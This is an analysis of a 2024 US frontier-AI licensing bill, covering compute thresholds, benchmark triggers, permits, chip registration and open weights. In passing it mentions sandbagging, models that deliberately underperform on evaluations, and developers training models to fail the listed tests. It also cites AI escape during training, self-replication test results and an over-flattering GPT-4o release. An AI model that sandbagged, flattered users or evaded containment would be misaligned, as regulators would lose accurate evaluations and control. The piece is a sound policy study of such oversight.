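The smaller model falls in the low tier, so Meta would have no duties for it. The larger one exceeds the threshold by a factor of more than six, so it falls in the medium tier.

Moving up again depends on what the system can do. If the 70-billion model turned out to give real help with a biological weapon, it would become high-concern without any change in its compute. It would also become high-concern if it came "very near" the best models in existence, even if every test found it harmless. The act's definition, as quoted, doesn't specify how near that is. This part of the test is relative, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. A model at the frontier in 2024 would be well behind it two years later, and if it had shown no dangerous capability, its owner could argue that it now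 belonged in the medium tier.

The phrase "final training run" is more ambiguous. It sensibly excludes experiments and failed attempts, but it also seems to exclude the computing a larger model used to write training text for a smaller one. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further for some purpose, is harder to classify. If the final run is only the fine-tuning, almost every adapted model is low-concern, however powerful the original. If it includes the original training, a hobbyist who fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter Llama model has trained a medium-concern system and must register it. Critics raised this worry about CAIP's first proposal in 2023, and one of them found 3,276 models by searching for "Llama-2" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

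### Registration and monthly testing

Section 7 requires anyone who trains a medium-concern system to register the plan beforehand. The registration covers who is training the system, the most compute they will use, where the training will happen (including any cloud service), the system's purpose, and its final scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models) that the agency selects. Mowshowitz thought it weird to ask for final scores before training starts, and he was unsure what it means to define the purpose of an AI. The drafters may have wanted predicted scores, which developers can forecast from smaller trial models, or actual scores added after training, and the bill should specify which.

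The developer must then test the system every month. If it scores 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer must stop training and report to the agency, because the system is now high-concern and needs permits. No official has to approve a medium-concern run in advance, so most developers in this tier would face only paperwork and testing.

But a training run can end before the first monthly test. Meta reported using about 6.4 million chip-hours to train the larger Llama 3 model, which would take about 17 days on 16,000 chips. A developer could therefore finish training a high-concern model before any test could prompt it to stop. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy called for a new round of testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). A similar rule would suit the medium tier better than monthly tests.

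Developers also have a reason to plan around the duty to stop, since 16,000 idle chips cost about $770,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. A company that expects to reach 80% would be wise to apply for high-concern permits before it starts, which is probably what the drafters wanted. A less scrupulous company could train the model to do badly on the listed tests, though the act makes it a crime to deliberately sabotage a score.

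### What 80% measures

Mowshowitz gives the number of the clause that lists the benchmarks but does not name them. The best clue is the Center for AI Policy's 2023 introduction on the forum LessWrong, which proposed requiring licences for models that scored above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from law to medicine. The Center said it had set the threshold just above the 68.9% scored by Llama 2, then the best openly available model. Anyone who wanted a model below that level could use Llama 2, so regulating weaker models would achieve little.

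The forum's readers objected strongly. One pointed out that dozens of adapted Llama 2 models already scored above 70% and were "laughably far from threats". Another, writing as 1a3orn, argued that a licensing office faced with thousands of harmless models would either scrutinise each one and make itself hated, or approve them all without looking. CAIP answered that it had deliberately set the threshold well below the level of catastrophe to give the government the legal power to refuse. It also dropped a separate criterion covering models trained on more than a trillion tokens, and announced that it would move to tiers, with only reporting required at the lower levels.

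The medium tier of the 2024 act carries out that promise and answers part of 1a3orn's objection, because registering a model takes officials much less time than licensing it. But the 80% trigger recreates the problem at the high-concern tier. If the drafters kept MMLU on the list, the larger Llama 3 model would have been high-concern on release, since Meta reported a score of 82% for it. The smaller one scored about 68%. OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed 86% a year before the bill came out, and the best models passed 90% in 2024. A score of 80% on MMLU is now ordinary, and it indicates broad academic knowledge more than any ability to build a weapon.

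The same percentage also represents a different level of skill on each test. MMLU's designers estimated that experts would score about 90%, so 80% is below expert level. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, specialists who had or were working towards doctorates scored about 65%, so a model that scored 80% would outperform them. It would make more sense to set a separate threshold for each test and to use tests of dangerous skills, such as finding software flaws or solving problems in a virology laboratory.

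### The undefined top tier

Section 9 creates a tier above high concern but leaves the definition to the agency. Mowshowitz complained that the drafters should have offered at least a provisional definition, and compared the gap to the placeholders in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks at the time. Until the agency wrote its rules, such a system would presumably need the high-concern permits, because anything dangerous enough for the top tier has at least one dangerous capability.

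The bill lists what the agency should consider in setting the requirements. The agency would ask whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe and whether mathematical proofs show that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably does what people intend, even in unfamiliar conditions. It would also ask whether the system is inherently unable to assist with weapons of mass destruction, replicate on its own, or speed up science and engineering enough to threaten national security.

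Mowshowitz answered no to all five for any system that belonged in the tier. He allowed that the first two answers might change with a new architecture or with the work of the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who wants AI systems to produce proofs that their actions are safe. But he read the section as a formal way of forbidding such systems until someone finds better methods.

The demand for proof is the hardest to meet. A proof needs an exact statement of what it proves, and nobody has written down "does what people intend" in a form a computer could check. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks, for example that changing a few pixels will not alter how a network labels an image. Dalrymple's approach would require a mathematical model of the part of the world where the AI acts, a precise list of the outcomes to avoid, and a proof for each plan the AI proposes.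 That may work for a power grid, but it is much harder for a system that talks to millions of people about any subject.

The other tests are demanding because a model must lack the dangerous capability, not just refuse to use it. A developer can train a model to decline questions about nerve agents, but the knowledge remains in the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to get certain forbidden answers from the later one, but the institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The report also shows that success rates on the institute's tests of skills needed for self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, so leading models have been moving away from the act's standard.

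Testing alone can't establish inability either. If evaluators make n independent attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below roughly 3/n. After 3,000 failures, a success rate of one in a thousand would still be possible, and a popular model gets millions of requests a day. The calculation also assumes that the model performs as well as it can during the evaluation. The institute tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms.

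The last test has the largest consequences. People want very capable AI mainly because it could speed up science and engineering, and an AI that outperformed researchers in every field would certainly do so by enough to affect national security. It could almost certainly help with weapons too. Superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, would therefore fail these tests almost by definition. ControlAI's licensing plan reaches the same result through an explicit ban: "AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks." CAIP's approach is more flexible, since a developer who found a way to prove a system safe could at least present that proof to the agency.

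Mowshowitz is right about what the tests would do if the agency applied them strictly, but two gaps make the prohibition weaker than he suggests. The five items are considerations for the agency, so an Administrator who favoured faster development could write requirements that gave them little weight. The requirements he describes also apply to deployment, while a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone released it. A laboratory could train one under an ordinary high-concern permit and use it for internal research. The agency could refuse that permit, and the act directs it to consider whether a system might escape during training, but nothing in Mowshowitz's account of section 9 stops the training itself. If the drafters meant to forbid superintelligence, they should have applied the top tier's tests to training permits as well.

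### Whether 10^24 is the right line

Mowshowitz thought in 2024 that the medium tier should start higher, and other proposals of the period suggest the same. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, set its tier for "potential for major harm" at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the act's threshold. That comparison makes the act look stricter than it is, because the act's threshold triggers registration and testing, and the institute's tier for registration was based on early signs of a dangerous ability, with no compute figure.

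The cost of reaching the threshold of 10^24 operations is a better guide to whom it would affect. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, reaching the threshold takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.4 million to $2.1 million at $2 to $3 an hour. Well-funded start-ups and some universities can afford that.

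Many developers have now passed the act's line of 10^24 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI models, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, and the number above 10^24 must be considerably larger. Some of these models run on a good laptop. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 family, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, so the version with 8 billion adjustable values took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. A year earlier, a model of the same size fell in the low tier only because it was trained on less text.

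The European Union has had the same trouble with a threshold ten times higher. Its AI Act presumes that a general model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. The safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, its drafters warned that the threshold, which covered a handful of models when the law passed, might soon stop serving its purpose.

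Growth in spending makes a fixed line cover too much, while better algorithms make it miss dangerous models. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every h months, then C operations spent t months from now do the work of

C × 2^(t/h)

operations today. A commenter on the Center for AI Policy's 2023 post assumed a doubling each year (h = 12) and calculated that 10^24 operations would match 10^27 after ten years. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the halving takes about eight months, though their range ran from five to fourteen. With h = 8, the thousandfold gain takes under seven years. After three years, a run that just avoids the act's line would do the work of about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly what outside experts think it took to train GPT-4.

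Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, shows how quickly this can happen. It has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.2 × 10^23 operations and puts it in the low tier. Microsoft reported that it scored 84.8% on MMLU, higher than the larger Llama 3 model had scored eight months earlier with nearly eight times the compute. Developers in the low tier don't have to test their models, so the 80% trigger would never have applied to Phi-4. Larger models wrote much of Phi-4's training text, and the compute they used isn't counted. This omission makes Phi-4 look somewhat more efficient than it was, and it is also a loophole in the bill's definition.

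The two trends require opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it would exempt ordinary models but also more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. The commenter on CAIP's post preferred to halve the threshold every year, accepting that it would cover most people who work with generative AI within five to ten years. Another wanted to regulate only models within some percentage of the best available, which would keep the number small but stop regulating a dangerous model once better ones overtook it. The version of California's SB 1047 that *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model expected to perform as well as one trained at that level in 2024. This includes efficient models but requires someone to predict a model's performance before it is trained.

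*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper on how to classify AI models, lists other measures, including revenue, users, parameters, and how a model is used. Revenue and user numbers are easy to count but come too late for a law meant to act before training. The number of parameters is available early, but a small model trained for longer can outperform a large one. Compute is still better than these measures for deciding who must register and test, provided the test results decide the rest. CAIP raised its compute threshold to 10^26 in its 2025 rewrite of the bill.

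The drafters expected the thresholds to become outdated, so the bill would require the Administrator to review those for high concern by 1 September each year and fix any that were inadequate. But as Mowshowitz describes it, the review covers only the high-concern thresholds, so the agency could revisit the 10^24 threshold under its general power to make rules but would not have to. He also noticed that the review tests only whether a threshold is adequate, not whether it is still necessary. The one-way ratchet would also make it hard for the agency to raise the 10^24 threshold to spare laptop-sized models.

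A yearly review is also too slow. If the largest runs grow fourfold in a year and efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8, as an eight-month halving time implies, the frontier advances about elevenfold between reviews. The agency then has to complete a rulemaking. Congress could avoid much of this problem by writing a schedule into the statute that raises the registration line each year, along with a clause like California's for smaller models that match the performance of larger ones. An increase prescribed by statute would not count as the agency loosening a rule.

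### Narrow systems with broad abilities

Chilson claimed in Reason that the act would govern a wide range of AI, "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* in July 2024 that the bill explicitly exempts benign systems such as weather models. Green-Lowe is right about the practical effect. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 chips, which could have done at most about 2 × 10^22 operations in that time, a fiftieth of the act's threshold. A much larger weather model could use the act's short fast-track form, which is not quite an exemption.

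Jules Robins worried about the opposite error. He called the treatment of narrow systems "a potentially huge hole", because a powerful model built for one task may acquire broad abilities if they improve its performance on that task. For example, to predict supply and demand very well, a model would have to predict wars, harvests, elections and the behaviour of its competitors, and a system that could do all that would be useful for many other tasks.

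The medium tier's tests might not identify a model that takes in prices and shipping data and produces numbers. The developer would register its purpose as "economic forecasting", which is also on the fast-track list. If the benchmarks are written questions like those in MMLU, the model could not answer them, so it would never reach 80%. The high-concern definition still covers any system with a dangerous capability, whatever its purpose, but somebody would have to look for that capability first.

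Mowshowitz had considered the same loophole and doubted that a narrow purpose would much reduce a developer's obligations under the act. He thought the EU's rules were much worse in this respect, and argued that access to the fast track should depend on a system's underlying capabilities. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 rewrite instead exempts narrow AI. A modest fix to the 2024 text would require developers of any system above the compute threshold to test it for abilities outside its stated purpose before they could use the short form.

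## Permits, the chip registry and the scoring of applications

Section 8 requires four separate permits for a high-concern system, covering the hardware, the training, possession of the weights, and deployment. This account of the section follows Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause review.

| Permit | What it covers | What requires a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of hardware | Substantially changing it or adding to it |
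| Training | One particular system | Adding features that the original permit did not include |
| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Possession of any other set |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a specific set of users | Substantially changing the model or the user base |

Mowshowitz thought it made sense to separate the four stages, because each has its own risks. A thief can take weights that the developer never released, and a cloud company may own the chips but have no part in the training. He worried about how many applications a company would have to make in ordinary business, and wondered whether officials would approve trivial changes quickly and still examine the risky ones closely.

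Because of the word "substantially", operators wouldn't need to apply for a new hardware permit every time they replace a chip, which would be impractical. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, many of them due to faulty chips, during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. By contrast, xAI says it doubled its Memphis data centre from 100,000 to 200,000 chips in about three months, and an expansion of that size would clearly need a new permit.

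The word that matters for the training permit, "features", is much vaguer. When Mowshowitz asked Gemini to interpret it, the speculative answer was that even a new button for clearing the chat history might count, while an improvement in the model's speed would not. He pointed out that speed matters more for safety. The clause applies when a developer "wishes to add" a feature, so it seems to mean deliberate additions, such as teaching a text model to read images. If a model learned to find software flaws without anyone planning it, the developer would not need a new permit under this clause. A list of the abilities that matter would work better than "features".

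The weights permit has a similar problem. Training software periodically saves copies of the weights, and each copy contains different numbers, as does a version compressed to run on cheaper chips. Read literally, the rule would require a separate permit for each, so the agency would have to treat a model and its close variants as one set of weights.

Deployment permits would affect companies most often, because companies update their products frequently. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Under the bill, OpenAI would have needed a new permit first if the change counted as substantial, and the review might have caught the fault. But a company trying to repair a dangerous fault could face the same wait, and Mowshowitz described no exception for urgent repairs. He was also unsure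 what a substantial change of user base would mean. He suggested offering a broad permit and a narrow one, perhaps for research only, with looser standards for the narrow one.

### Permission that comes too late

A developer under this system could buy the hardware, pay for the training and then fail to get a deployment permit. Mowshowitz considered this a serious commercial risk because the applicant would not know in advance what would be enough to pass. The agency would also update its criteria at least once a year, so the standard could change while the model was in training.

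Nuclear power had the same difficulty when American utilities had to get one permit to build a reactor and then apply for a separate licence to run it. The Long Island Lighting Company spent more than $5 billion on its Shoreham plant, but state and county officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant never went into commercial operation. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a combined licence that settles most questions before construction, and Congress endorsed it in 1992.

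FAISA could copy this in part by stating, when it grants a training permit, which test results would be good enough for deployment. The developer would then know what it had to achieve. But the agency would be committing itself before anyone knew what the model could do, so it would need to keep the right to refuse if something unexpected turned up.

Clause (c)(1) exempts existing systems from these requirements. If Congress had passed the act in April 2024, OpenAI could have continued selling GPT-4, and people who had downloaded Llama 2 could have kept it. CAIP had little choice about the downloaded models, because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have copied.

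Such exemptions can also protect old products from newer and safer ones. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set its strictest standards for new power plants and old ones that underwent major changes, which gave utilities a reason to keep running old coal plants without upgrading them. The effect would probably be weaker in AI, because a model loses most of its commercial value within a year or two.

### The two-page form

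Clause (d)(1) would spare some specialised systems most of the application work by creating a fast-track form of less than two pages. Its examples include self-driving cars, navigation, fraud detection, recommendation engines, weather and economic forecasting, mineral exploration, search engines and image generators.

Mowshowitz thought the list started well and got worse towards the end, because an image generator can do frightening things from a short text request. Its last two categories have also become harder to distinguish from frontier models. Google put AI-written answers at the top of its American search results a month after the bill's launch, and in 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. A company could now plausibly describe a frontier model as a search engine or an image generator.

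The list may be meant mainly for small adaptations. Mowshowitz could see the argument that a company fine-tuning someone else's model to recommend products shouldn't have to file a full application. Restricting the short form to systems built on a model that already has a permit, or systems that can do only one thing, would still spare such companies the full application and would close most of the loophole.

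The act covers weather models, as Chilson wrote in Reason, although Green-Lowe replied that it exempts them. The list names weather forecasting, but this only entitles a developer to a shorter application, and the developer still has to apply for a permit.

Most weather models are low-concern and need no permit. A developer would need the fast track only if the agency classed its model as high-concern, perhaps because the best weather model in the world is arguably "at or very near the frontier of AI development". So Chilson is right that the act could apply to a weather model, and Green-Lowe was wrong to call the short form an exemption, though few forecasters would need it. CAIP had used "exemption" loosely since 2023, when a staff member applied the word to the planned fast track for harmless models that technically met the definition.

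### Fees, audits and insurance

Developers would pay a fee that the agency would set, with some support for small businesses. Fast-track applicants, researchers and open-source projects would be exempt. For comparison, the FDA charged about $4 million in 2024 to review a new drug application with clinical data. OpenAI could easily have afforded one fee of that size for GPT-4, which Sam Altman has said cost more than $100 million to train. But a developer might owe the fee four times for a single model, and again after each substantial change.

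The agency could also require precautions as a condition of approval. Clause (e)(3) lists third-party evaluations and audits, penetration testing (hiring experts to try to break in), limits on the use of compute, and watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI output), and it allows the agency to add others. If the agency leaves out anything on the list, it has to explain why. This reverses the usual position, in which an agency has to justify what it demands. Requiring an explanation makes sense for audits, but less so for watermarks, which would do nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

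Outside audits would help an agency that couldn't hire enough experts. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The Center for AI Policy relied on audits more heavily in its 2025 rewrite, which describes its permits as "based on independent private audits".

The agency could also require insurance, which Mowshowitz welcomed with "Yes, please." Insurers risk their own money, so they have a reason to examine a developer's precautions and charge careless companies more. But no insurer could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people. American law addresses this problem in nuclear power by requiring each large reactor to carry about $500 million of cover. All the operators share the cost above that amount, and the law caps total liability. Insurance would be most useful against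 medium-sized accidents, and the agency would have to rely on permits to prevent the catastrophes that led CAIP to write the bill.

### What an applicant would submit

The agency would score each application against a rubric of factors. Four factors apply generally, and each permit adds its own. The bill leaves the weights, the pass mark and the design of the forms to the agency, so the last column gives examples of evidence that would fit each factor.

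| Permit | Factor | What an applicant might submit |
|---|---|---|
| All | Plan for liability insurance or other ways to reduce risk | An insurance policy or an insurer's offer |
| All | Plan for detecting and reporting incidents | Monitoring procedures and reporting deadlines |
| All | Demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities | Past predictions next to the actual results |
| All | Resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to carry out the plans | Accounts, staff qualifications and compliance record |
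| Hardware | Customer checks | Procedures for confirming who rents the chips |
| Hardware | Cybersecurity | Penetration test results |
| Hardware | Protection against physical theft | Site security plans and chip inventories |
| Weights | Awareness of customers' real identities | Identity checks and customer records |
| Weights | Preventing theft | Encryption and limits on staff access |
| Weights | Limiting access to permit holders | Access logs matched to permits |
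| Weights | How dangerous the weights are | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Training | Maximum intended capabilities | A list of abilities and expected test scores |
| Training | Why that level is safe | A written argument with evidence |
| Training | A theory predicting how capabilities will develop | Forecasts based on smaller models |
| Training | Response to wrong predictions | Rules for halting the run and telling the government |
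| Training | Compute budget and schedule | Planned operations, chips and dates |
| Training | Protection against the model escaping | Network isolation and tests of it |
| Training | Who learns what, and when | A reporting schedule for staff and officials |
| Training | Detecting unauthorised access | Alarms and access logs |
| Deployment | Evidence of robust alignment | Results of tests under hostile conditions |
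| Deployment | Traceability | Methods of linking output or misuse to its source |
| Deployment | Preventing use, access and reverse engineering where AI safety laws are inadequate | Location and identity checks |
| Deployment | Preventing later changes from adding risk | Controls on fine-tuning and plug-ins |
| Deployment | Monitoring and shutdown | A tested procedure for withdrawing the model |
| Deployment | Danger of advancing AI, surviving alone or spreading | Tests of AI research and self-replication |
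| Deployment | Direct catastrophic risks | Tests involving biological weapons and hacking |

Mowshowitz called the rubrics "a great start" and was impressed that the drafters had included escape during training. He was much less happy about the scoring, because adding up points allows a strength in one area to make up for a fatal weakness in another. Suppose the agency marked each of the eight training factors out of ten and set the pass mark at 80%. An applicant with full marks on seven factors and nothing on preventing escape would score

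70 / 80 = 87.5%

and get its permit. Nothing in his account stops the agency from setting a minimum for each factor too, and it should, because an intruder needs only one weak point. Mowshowitz wanted more of the factors to be plain requirements that a developer either meets or doesn't.

Developers can already meet part of what sounds like the most ambitious demand, a theory of how capabilities will develop. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict. A model's loss doesn't show whether it can plan a cyberattack, so an honest applicant would have to admit that its theory covered the dangerous abilities poorly.

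That is why the plan for wrong predictions matters. Chilson complained in Reason that if a model "proves too competent, the agency can halt the research". The bill does allow this, by design. If a model far exceeds its developer's forecast, the developer doesn't understand it well. A pause to investigate is then reasonable, though the developer would want to know in advance how large an error would trigger one.

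One deployment factor would require a developer to have a plan to prevent use and reverse engineering in places that lack adequate AI safety legislation. Mowshowitz objected that if the precautions are good enough, users can be anywhere. The agency would also have to judge other countries' laws, which is slow work. The European Union makes similar judgments about data protection laws and had approved only about 15 jurisdictions by 2024. Few countries had any law on frontier AI that year, so on a strict reading most of the world would not meet the standard. A reader commenting on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a forum copy of Mowshowitz's commentary, complained that the bill otherwise hardly acknowledges that other countries can build AI, and wanted American diplomats to seek a worldwide agreement.

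### Reputation and favouritism

The general factors drew the sharpest criticism because they assess the applicant as well as its plans. Mowshowitz took the reference to reputation to mean that following the rules would not entitle a developer to a permit, and that officials could mark down a company they disliked. He thought this "could absolutely be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit", or to locking out newcomers in general.

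He was also suspicious of "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", but this factor is easier to defend. The agency could compare a developer's earlier predictions with what happened, which leaves little room for favouritism. The factor does help established companies, since a new one has no record, but a newcomer could build one by first publishing forecasts for small models. Registering medium-concern systems might also help newcomers build a record. If the benchmark scores that developers must submit are predictions, each registered run would add to its developer's forecasting record.

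Reputation has no comparable measure. Federal licensing law has long used similar language, and both the Communications Act and the Atomic Energy Act let the regulator consider an applicant's "character". Broadcast licensing has been exposed to political pressure. In 1972 President Nixon, angry about the Watergate coverage, told aides that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included his supporters had challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The challenges failed, but the company's share price fell by half while they were pending. In 1986 the Federal Communications Commission narrowed its definition of character, mainly to breaches of its own rules, dishonesty towards it and certain kinds of proven misconduct elsewhere. CAIP's bill would be safer with a similarly narrow definition of reputation.

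Recent events make the worry more concrete. The *Frontier AI Framework*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described in 2026 how the administration had used export controls that June to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. It argued that the government was punishing companies for refusing requests under a supposedly voluntary scheme.

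The think tank is a frequent critic of the administration, and its claim about punishment is partly a claim about motives. The episode still shows that officials can block a model without any licensing law. Under CAIP's bill, Anthropic would at least have had a list of factors, a score and a way to appeal. But a score for reputation would also give a hostile official lawful grounds for a refusal that now looks improper.

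The argument for discretion is that companies get around fixed rules. Mowshowitz thought any purely technical standard would be too easy to game. If officials couldn't consider whether a lab was acting in bad faith, they would need much stricter rules for everyone, and even those would miss some dangers. In October 2022, for example, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing power but a data exchange speed of 400 gigabytes a second. The department took a year to close the loophole.

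Mowshowitz wanted officials to enforce the spirit of the rules but said the bill as written required too much trust in those officials, and he didn't resolve the dilemma. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, on the administration's 2026 review scheme, suggests a compromise. Officials could publish the level of compute or capability that triggers a review but keep the test questions classified. Developers would then know whether the rules applied to them but couldn't train a model to pass the test. The same approach would suit CAIP's rubrics, with public pass marks and secret tests.

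Vague standards are also a constitutional weakness if permits restrict speech. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let a mayor decide which newspapers could put vending boxes on city pavements, because nothing limited his discretion. Whether this reasoning applies to AI is unsettled. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights. It still classes restrictions on releasing open models or offering a model through an online service as administrative prior restraints, meaning official control of speech before it happens. If courts agree, "reputation" would be the factor most likely to be struck down.

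### Open weights

Clause (k) covers models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, often called open source models. The agency must consider fairly both the risk that an open model may be impossible to withdraw later and the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development". It may make "no automatic determinations", so it has to score each open model on every factor.

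Mowshowitz concluded that an open model would get nothing on the first five deployment factors, because anyone can fine-tune away its alignment and the developer can't trace who uses it, keep it out of particular countries, prevent harmful modifications or shut it down. He thought a high-concern model with open weights "must be illegal, period", and that clause (k) was worded to avoid saying so. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* also wanted a stronger stand against dangerous open-weight models.

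The evidence mostly supports him on these factors. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Filtering the training data offers open developers a partial solution. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed material related to biological weapons from a small model's training text, and the model still lacked that information after extensive adversarial fine-tuning. Someone could still supply the missing information in a prompt, and the developer still couldn't trace or withdraw the model. But the method might earn an application marks for alignment, later changes and catastrophic risk.

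Mowshowitz also does not consider models that are high-concern only because they are near the frontier. Clause (k) is useful for such a model, because the agency could decide that the benefits of publication outweigh a risk nobody has found. If the agency refused, the developer could wait until better models overtook its own and moved it to the medium tier, where publication needs no permit. The act would therefore work more like a delay than a ban for harmless models, though Mowshowitz's conclusion holds for a model with a known dangerous capability.

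The weights permit is a further obstacle to public release, because everyone who downloaded a high-concern model would possess its weights and need a permit for them. The rubric's criteria also include a plan to limit access to people with the proper permits, and a public download can't limit access that way.

This probably explains Chilson's best-known complaint about open source. In Reason he wrote that projects "must somehow verify and track the identities of all users" and ensure that each has a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe denied that the act would force all open-source AI projects to track their users. He pointed out that open-source projects would pay no application fees, and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly to avoid disadvantaging open approaches.

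Green-Lowe's reply doesn't really answer the objection. A fee waiver has nothing to do with checking identities, and he neither quoted nor explained the phrase about pro-social interest. That phrase fits Mowshowitz's summary of the rest of clause (k) as a test of whether an open system would be acceptable if it weren't actually open. It looks like a condition for sharing a high-concern model with a vetted group. Green-Lowe is right about open-source projects in general, since nearly all of them produce low- or medium-concern systems that need no permit. Chilson is right, or nearly so, about the few that would need one, because a project that checked every user would have given up most of what people mean by open source.

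### The chip registry

Section 12 would set up a register of high-performance AI hardware. According to Chilson in Reason, anyone who wants to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip would have to file a form, and failing to do so would be a crime. The agency could use the register to track chips from the manufacturer to the data centre and check them against its hardware permits, so that officials could question a company that had collected thousands of chips without applying for a permit.

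A run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 hours on one Nvidia H100, so a developer with roughly 1,000 of them could finish it in a month. The agency needs records of small transfers, even though a single chip is not a concern by itself, because a buyer who wanted to avoid attention could collect 1,000 chips a few at a time. It could reduce the reporting burden by accepting one form for a whole shipment and exempting moves within a company.

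Mowshowitz wanted the bill to specify what counts as high-performance, and export rules show how it could. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes a rule that identifies chips by their total processing performance and memory bandwidth. Total processing performance is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads and writes its memory. The rule changed the review of export licences for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

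The choice of numbers decides who fills in forms. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

on the first measure. The export rules of 2023 set their main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that sold for $1,599 at its launch, scores about 5,300. If FAISA adopted the same threshold and nothing else, a parent who gave one to a teenager would have to report it, and Chilson's complaint about gifts would be fair. Adding a minimum memory bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes a second would exclude the gaming card, which manages about 1,000, and keep the H100.

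The registry also depends on people telling the truth. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine American efforts to keep advanced AI from China. A new form would not deter smugglers who already ignore export law. But a registry would help investigators, who could visit a data centre and check whether the chips on the form were there. Without regular inspections, CAIP's version would mainly record the chips of people who were obeying the law. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* recommends a chip registry to American policymakers, among other measures.

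### Training without a data centre

Jules Robins, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed to a recent Google paper suggesting that developers might train a frontier model "SETI style", without collecting specialised hardware in one place. The name refers to SETI@home, in which volunteers' home computers searched radio signals for signs of alien life. If AI training could work this way, the agency might not see any large chip purchase or suspicious data centre.

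Ordinary training needs fast links between chips because they share results at every step. Newer methods reduce this traffic. In one that Google DeepMind published in 2023, groups of machines train separately and combine results only about once every 500 steps. Mowshowitz accepted that the government could eventually lose its ability to monitor compute, but he expected distributed training to stay very inefficient and hard to scale to dangerous models for a while.

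Later results so far fit that forecast. In November 2024, Prime Intellect finished a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens at sites on three continents. Training took about 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual rule of thumb, roughly a seventeenth of the act's first threshold. The project used H100s, which the register would have recorded. Developers can hide a data centre by spreading its chips over several sites, but the register would still record the chip purchases, so only training on unregistered hardware would escape it altogether.

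An RTX 4090 gaming card can do perhaps 6.6 × 10^13 useful operations a second in training. If linking the cards together didn't slow them down, about 2,000 of them could reach 10^24 operations in 90 days, and about 39,000 could reach the 2 × 10^25 that outside experts estimate was used to train GPT-4.

In practice, slow connections make it hard to train a large model on scattered home computers. Training a model with 70 billion adjustable values normally takes about 16 bytes of memory per value, or 1.1 terabytes, and one card holds 24 gigabytes. Each copy of the model would therefore need about 47 cards in constant communication, over home lines thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre. At least until researchers find better ways to split a model up, distributed training on ordinary hardware threatens the 10^24 threshold more than it threatens control of the largest models.

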